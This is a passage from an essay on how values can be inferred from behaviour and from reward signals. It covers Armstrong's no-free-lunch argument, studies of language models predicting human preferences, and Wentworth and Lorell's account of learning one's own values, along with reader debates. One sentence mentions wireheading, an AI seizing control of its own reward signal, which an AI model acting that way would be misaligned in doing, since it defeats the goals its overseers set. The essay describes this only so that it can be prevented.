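- Black-box access reveals what the agent does in any situation, which is its policy.
- White-box access reveals the algorithm inside, but with no labels on its parts.
- Structured white-box access reveals the algorithm with labels such as "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector".

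Armstrong thinks simplicity helps an observer infer an algorithm from behaviour, but not decide which parts of the algorithm to label "beliefs" and which "preferences". Someone could swap the two labels without changing the algorithm. They could also reduce both parts to channels and call everything else the action selector, which almost recreates the indifferent planner. To rule out such labellings, an observer has to add assumptions about preferences, such as that they change more slowly than beliefs. A scientist with a perfect map of Ash's brain would have the same problem, even with the reward signals that Wentworth and Lorell treat as evidence about values.

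Readers of the post disagreed about how serious this is. One suggested that preferences might be something onlookers calculate from many parts of the agent, rather than a part themselves, which would fit Taylor's doubts about finding values in the brain. Another was more hopeful, arguing that when hockey teams switch ends, it is much easier to describe what happens next if one separates what each team wants from how it plays. An AI system might find the same division useful. Armstrong replied that this division may be simple only for those who already understand minds as humans do, and that researchers should test this.

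### Recent work

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, show how much an observer's conclusions depend on what the observer assumes about how a person chooses. The person in their study is still learning what is best, like a viewer trying out different kinds of film. If the observer assumes only that the learner's average loss per choice eventually shrinks to zero, the observer can find the best option by copying the learner's latest choice. But no method can guarantee finding out how much better that option is than the others.

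A stronger assumption lets an observer infer more. Suppose the learner's choices settle into a pattern called Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(βR), where R is the option's reward and β measures how reliably the person picks better options. An observer who knows β can then calculate the differences between rewards from how often the person picks each option. If Ash ends up buying ice cream on 80 per cent of evenings and salad on 20 per cent, and β is 1, the reward of ice cream is higher than that of salad by ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2), or about 1.39. If β is 2, the difference is only about 0.69. If β were −1, the same purchases would mean that Ash prefers salad by about 1.39. Abdel Sadek and colleagues require β to be zero or more, so their assumption excludes the possibility that Ash dislikes ice cream but usually buys it, before the observer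 sees any purchases.

Language models may also pick up normative assumptions from human writing, which is full of judgements about what people want and where they go wrong. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso says that training on human data gives models a fairly innate understanding of human values.

In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested something close to this on the models of that year. They asked models to predict which of two gambles people would choose, using 9,831 problems that people had already answered. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with always picking the gamble with the higher expected value. People's real choices correlated with that strategy at only 0.48. But when GPT-4o was asked to infer what people liked from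 47 observed choices, its answers correlated at 0.97 with the inferences that human participants drew. People also tend to assume that others are more rational than they really are, so the model seems to have acquired a human normative assumption, including its flaws.

Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, tested a newer model, GPT-5.4, against what people say they want. They asked the model and 2,907 Americans to choose between pairs of life stories that varied in income, age at death, hardship at work and other details. Across 29,748 human choices, the model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's did. They estimate that the model identified the majority preference in 86 to 92 per cent of pairs. The dollar values it implied for a longer life and for avoiding hardship at work were within 50 per cent of the human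 ones. The model couldn't have copied these results, because the team collected its answers before publishing the results.

This is good evidence that a model can learn what most people would say they prefer. We still have to assume that people want what they say they prefer, though this assumption is more plausible than most. Abdel Haq and colleagues also did not test whether the model could identify particular individuals' preferences. A helper with the same ability might know that most people in Ash's position would choose the ice cream without knowing whether Ash would rather have help walking past the shop.

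## Wentworth and Lorell on learning one's own values

Ash might not know the answer to that question either. Wentworth and Lorell built an account of values around this kind of uncertainty in two LessWrong posts, *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* in September 2024 and *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* a month later. They argue that people learn what they value in much the same way as they learn about anything else, by forming beliefs and revising them when new evidence comes in.

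### Learning and learning about

Wentworth and Lorell distinguish two meanings of "learning". An animal that presses a lever more often because food follows has learned in the sense that its behaviour has adapted, even if it has no internal representation of the lever or the food. To learn about something, the animal would need to have an internal representation of it and update that representation to match it better.

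Wentworth and Lorell argue that people learn about their values, and they cite the way people talk as evidence. People say that something they thought they wanted turned out to be disappointing, that a goal they pursued for years was only a social script, or that they are embarrassed by what they believed, as teenagers, to be the highest aim of life. Each is describing a belief about their own values that they now think was wrong, rather than just reporting that one urge has replaced another.

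Wentworth and Lorell admit that people could reword all this without mentioning beliefs about values. But they take people's ability to understand such talk as strong evidence that something in people's heads works like beliefs about values. The evidence is weaker than they suggest, because people also easily understand talk about luck running out. It does still count against equating values with what people say they want, since people so often take back what they said.

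### Reward as evidence

If people learn about their values, something must serve as evidence, but facts about how the world is do not seem to settle how it ought to be. Philosophers call this difficulty the is-ought gap. A second puzzle is the role of the brain's reward signals, such as enjoyment and disgust, which clearly influence what people value but are not themselves the values. Wentworth and Lorell address both puzzles by proposing that reward signals are the evidence from which people learn their values. Marcus Hutter and Tom Everitt had already described an idealised version of this, mainly to stop an AI system from wireheading, which means taking control of its own reward signal instead of pursuing what the signal is about.

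The main example in *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* is a person eating escamoles, a Mexican dish, for the first time:

1. The diner enjoys the taste, and so comes to believe that they value escamoles highly.
2. Someone tells the diner that escamoles are ant larvae. The diner imagines them squirming, feels disgusted, and lowers the estimate.
3. Someone else says that escamoles are very healthy. The diner feels nothing in particular, but already believes that they value health, so the estimate rises as far as they trust the speaker.
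4. The diner thinks it over. They know that they recoil automatically from putting insects in their mouth, so the disgust says less about their values than it seemed to. They partly reverse the downgrade, though they may still feel some disgust.

The fourth stage is an example of what statisticians call explaining away. Lorell illustrated it with a pavement that could be wet from either rain or a sprinkler. Someone who knows the pavement is wet should think rain less likely after learning that the sprinkler was on.

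An example with invented numbers shows how much difference this can make. Suppose the diner starts with a probability of 0.3 that they disvalue escamoles. The probability of disgust is 0.9 if they do and 0.1 if they don't. Feeling disgusted then raises the probability that they disvalue escamoles to (0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1), or about 0.79. Now suppose the diner knows about a reflex against insects that raises those two probabilities of disgust to 0.99 and 0.9. The same calculation gives (0.3 × 0.99) ÷ (0.3 × 0.99 + 0.7 × 0.9), or about 0.32, so the same feeling of disgust tells the diner almost nothing about whether they disvalue the food.

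This works only if the reflex is not itself one of the diner's values. A reader asked how anyone could know that, and Wentworth answered that he did not yet understand when people discount their built-in reactions. Another reader, Johannes C. Mayer, thought that a sadist who enjoys hurting people but doesn't endorse it has two conflicting values. Lorell replied that sadists who are sure they are hardwired to enjoy cruelty might come to doubt that they really value it. But a parent's tenderness toward a baby is presumably hardwired too. Few parents would take that as a reason to doubt that they value the child, so something besides a feeling's origin must determine whether it is evidence of a value.

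### In what sense values are real

In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Wentworth and Lorell ask what beliefs about values refer to. They imagine a television showing a computer-generated object, a "squirgle", that exists only on the screen. Viewers can notice a scratch on it and predict that the scratch will be there later. The squirgle is a thing to the extent that viewers can describe all the images more compactly as pictures of one object. Similarly, a person's values are a thing to the extent that one consistent valuation compactly describes their reward signals.

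Suppose a record of 1,000 of Ash's reward signals lists each one only as good or bad, which takes 1,000 bits. Suppose also that a 50-bit description of what Ash values predicts 95 per cent of them correctly. An efficient code can list the exceptions in about 286 bits, so the whole record fits into about 336 bits. If no description predicted the signals better than a coin toss, none would shorten the record, and a sceptic would be right to deny that Ash has any values in this sense.

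Wentworth and Lorell accept that the sceptic could be right, and they report no test of the model. In January 2025 Wentworth wrote that the model should be testable in principle, and that if it did not hold at least approximately for people, it would probably make no sense to talk about human values as he defines them. There would then be no such values to learn, although people would still have cravings, plans and opinions.

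Compression also separates a change in values from a change in beliefs about them. Suppose that halfway through the record, everything Ash liked becomes unpleasant and everything Ash disliked becomes pleasant. The first description is then right for only half of the whole record. Two 50-bit descriptions, plus ten bits to date the switch and 286 for the exceptions, take 396 bits, so the better account is that Ash's values changed. Wentworth and Lorell think ageing and pregnancy can change people's values like this. They contrast such changes with the case of someone who thinks they value power but is surprisingly squeamish when they have to step on others to get it. If this person would have been squeamish all along, they were wrong about their values, which stayed the same.

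People who know what drugs do can treat a drug rush as interference with the signal rather than as information about their values. Similarly, when half of a television screen turns solid blue, viewers assume that the set is faulty, because sets often fail that way.

One commenter complained that calling a concept "real" could mean three things: that it matches something in the physical world, that it matches something in another domain, such as mathematics or the Harry Potter books, or that it only helps people predict what they are about to sense or feel. The commenter thought the argument established only the last, while the title suggested the first.

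The reply was that useful concepts are often of the last kind, even in physics. In a simple statistical model of a gas, the particles' velocities vary around zero, and the temperature determines how widely. Someone who measured every velocity could estimate the temperature but not determine it exactly. With 200 velocities the estimate would typically be off by about 10 per cent, and with 20,000 by about 1 per cent. As in the comparison with fiction, one can still imagine a world in which the temperature is an exact number, such as a computer program that uses it to generate the velocities. Values can be real in this sense even if they can't be fully read from a brain, because even a complete record of someone's reward signals might leave some questions about their values unsettled.

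### Drugs, salt and lost rewards

The same commenter disagreed more strongly about drugs. Some people call a drug awesome and plan to take it again, while others feel hijacked by it. In the commenter's view, the difference lies in how they react to the thought of themselves pursuing the drug. People who find that thought attractive regard the craving as their own, and people who find it unpleasant regard the craving as an intrusion. Someone made drowsy by an allergy pill may at first resent the pill, then give up on the day's work and decide they want to sleep. So people who conclude that something has hacked their rewards may be expressing another feeling rather than detecting a fault.

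The reply was that the account allows for this, because the drug and the idea of oneself pursuing it can produce different rewards, so people can value them differently. That is true, but it does not show whether the enthusiast or the person who feels hijacked is right, since the enthusiast may know just as much about the drug's chemistry.

Another commenter thought that the account equated values with reward, and gave the example of salt-starved rats. The example comes from Steven Byrnes's *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, which discusses an experiment by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge. The rats had never lacked salt before the experiment. The commenter said that salt is punishing for them at first but rewarding once they are short of it. The commenter found it more insightful to say that the rats had valued a stable internal balance all along than to say that they had switched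 from disliking salt to liking it. The reply was that the compression test already allows for this. If "salt is good when the body needs it" describes all the signals better than two separate valuations do, the rats' values never changed. This is a good answer, and it shows that values in this sense can stay the same while rewards reverse.

A third commenter imagined a person who loses all reward signals and feels neither excitement nor disgust, but has a device that can program the signals back in. The person would probably use their remaining beliefs about their values to decide which rewards to restore, so the commenter asked whether values must be more than what the reward signals show. The reply compared the brain to a messaging app that keeps its messages in a database and copies in a faster, less stable store. If the database is wiped, engineers can refill it from the copies, but they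 would still call the database the authoritative record in normal use.

The analogy explains why one strange case need not overturn the account, but not what makes the restored rewards correct. Wentworth and Lorell could say that the person's past signals still determine this, even if nobody can now consult them. On that view, a person who had always overestimated how much they valued power would program in the wrong reward and have no way to find out.

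### Values that come from other people

Other people can influence reward signals too. A commenter on *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* described a child who learns from hard-working peers to feel good about dutiful work, but who might have learned to love puzzles if their parents had been scientists. The commenter also described people who move to a new community and share its politics a few years later, and people who come to feel rewards based on a falsehood because of a subtly bad argument. The commenter thought the bad argument was the easy case, since the fault lies in the person's reasoning. The child and the newcomers may not have made any mistake.

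Wentworth addressed this kind of influence in *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, posted in November 2025. He uses "goodness" for whatever messages people spread about what others should value, while values show up in the "yumminess" or yearning that people feel when they imagine something. A reader objected that the two overlap, citing a 12-year-old girl who has picked up a taste for crop tops and giant sweatpants from older teenagers. Wentworth agreed that the style is one of her values if it excites her in itself, wherever she got the taste. If she is mostly anxious about fitting in, she values being liked instead.

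Wentworth refers readers of the 2025 post to the two from 2024, but that post differs from them in some ways. In the earlier account, the diner could feel disgust and reason that it revealed little about their values. The 2025 post puts more weight on the feeling itself, although Wentworth still says that people lack easy access to their values. He also warns against acting on whatever feels best in the moment. His invented character Albert does this and ends up broke, or shut out by people who no longer trust him.

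This measure also changes the case of the sadist. When asked about someone who loves torturing animals, Wentworth gave practical reasons to refrain, such as keeping friends who would hate it. Lorell had suggested that the sadist might not really value cruelty, but Wentworth did not. He also said that heroin can overwrite a person's values, whereas in 2024 he and Lorell treated a drug rush as interference. Both could be true if a single rush is an exception in the record and a long addiction is a new pattern, but Wentworth does not say when one becomes the other.

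The 2025 measure also works poorly for duties. One commenter values helping sick friends but finds the thought of shopping for them merely annoying. The 2024 account explains this better. Someone can learn from many other feelings that they care about a friend and apply that belief to a tedious errand, just as the diner applied a belief about health to ant larvae.

### Felt wants and the values behind them

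Daystar Eld claims that people know what they want, while Wentworth and Lorell claim that people do not know their own values. These claims are compatible because, on Wentworth and Lorell's account, a felt want is only part of the evidence from which a person infers what they value. Ash can be certain of craving ice cream tonight and still be wrong about how much Ash values it overall. A diner can be certain of feeling disgusted but doubt that the disgust reveals a value.

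The two views also partly agree about Bryce. On both, Bryce cannot refute Ash's craving by listing the effects of sugar. But on Wentworth and Lorell's account, those facts could change what Ash believes about the value of ice cream without changing the craving. Bryce might also notice a pattern in Ash's reactions that Ash had missed. Daystar Eld allows outsiders to advise on how to get what one wants. On Wentworth and Lorell's account, outsiders can also help with working out what one values, but they don't have authority over it, since Ash has far more of the evidence than Bryce does.

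The two accounts differ more over feelings that a person disowns. Daystar Eld would count both the diner's disgust and their liking for the taste as real wants, which the person then has to weigh. Wentworth and Lorell let the person decide that one of these feelings was never good evidence of a value. This could help someone who has been shamed by others, if they recognise that an aversion is only a fear of disapproval. Wentworth's 2025 example is a gay man who is still attracted to men but has learned to feel ashamed of it. But Bryce could use the same idea to tell Ash that the craving is just sugar acting on the brain, not what Ash really values. Daystar Eld wrote the essay to protect people from that kind of remark.

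### Reward signals and the no-free-lunch theorem

Neither of the 2024 posts mentions Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, so applying it to them is a matter of interpretation. Wentworth and Lorell do have an advantage, because the theorem is about behaviour and they rely on evidence from inside the person. When a commenter described values as after-the-fact explanations of behaviour, the reply was that the account finds values in patterns of reward, not behaviour. If two people bought the same ice cream every evening but only one enjoyed it, an observer who could see their reward signals could tell them apart.

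But the observer would first have to decide which signals count as reward. If Ash feels strongly drawn to ice cream but would be better off with salad, the pleasure of eating might favour the salad, while the yearning Ash feels when imagining dessert would favour the ice cream. A brain scan might one day detect both, but it would not show which to call evidence of value, as Armstrong argued about labelling the parts of an algorithm. Wentworth comes close to this point in the discussion of *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, where he writes that at some stage "one needs to figure out what counts as evidence about value".

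The observer also has to assume that pleasure is a sign of value. The record of Ash's rewards would compress almost exactly as well if Ash valued the opposite of everything in the 50-bit description and pleasure were a sign of disvalue. Everyone would reject this interpretation, but only because they already accept that people tend to enjoy what they value. That is a normative assumption, though one of the most plausible there could be.

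Compression is a version of Occam's razor, so it has some of the same limits. The shortest description of an addict's rewards might be that they value the drug, since treating the drug as interference means describing the interference too. One reader gave the example of someone who loves singing but finds it meaningless when ill. Illness might be distorting the reward signal, or the person might value singing only when healthy, and the reader saw no evidence that could show which was true. Wentworth agreed that two people with much the same rewards could reach different conclusions about their values because they started from different assumptions, and that no data would reconcile those conclusions.

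This matters less for people learning about their own values than for a machine learning about them from outside. Ash's brain already treats some feelings as evidence of Ash's values and discounts others, and Ash can rely on it without proof that it does so correctly. A machine could try to copy this by treating as reward the signals that Ash's brain uses to revise its beliefs about what Ash values. Its designers would then need fewer separate assumptions about cravings, habits and reflexes, and neuroscientists could check part of the assumption that remained. The machine would still have to work out which of Ash's brain states are beliefs about values. If Ash wrongly dismissed a feeling as a reflex, the machine would dismiss it too.
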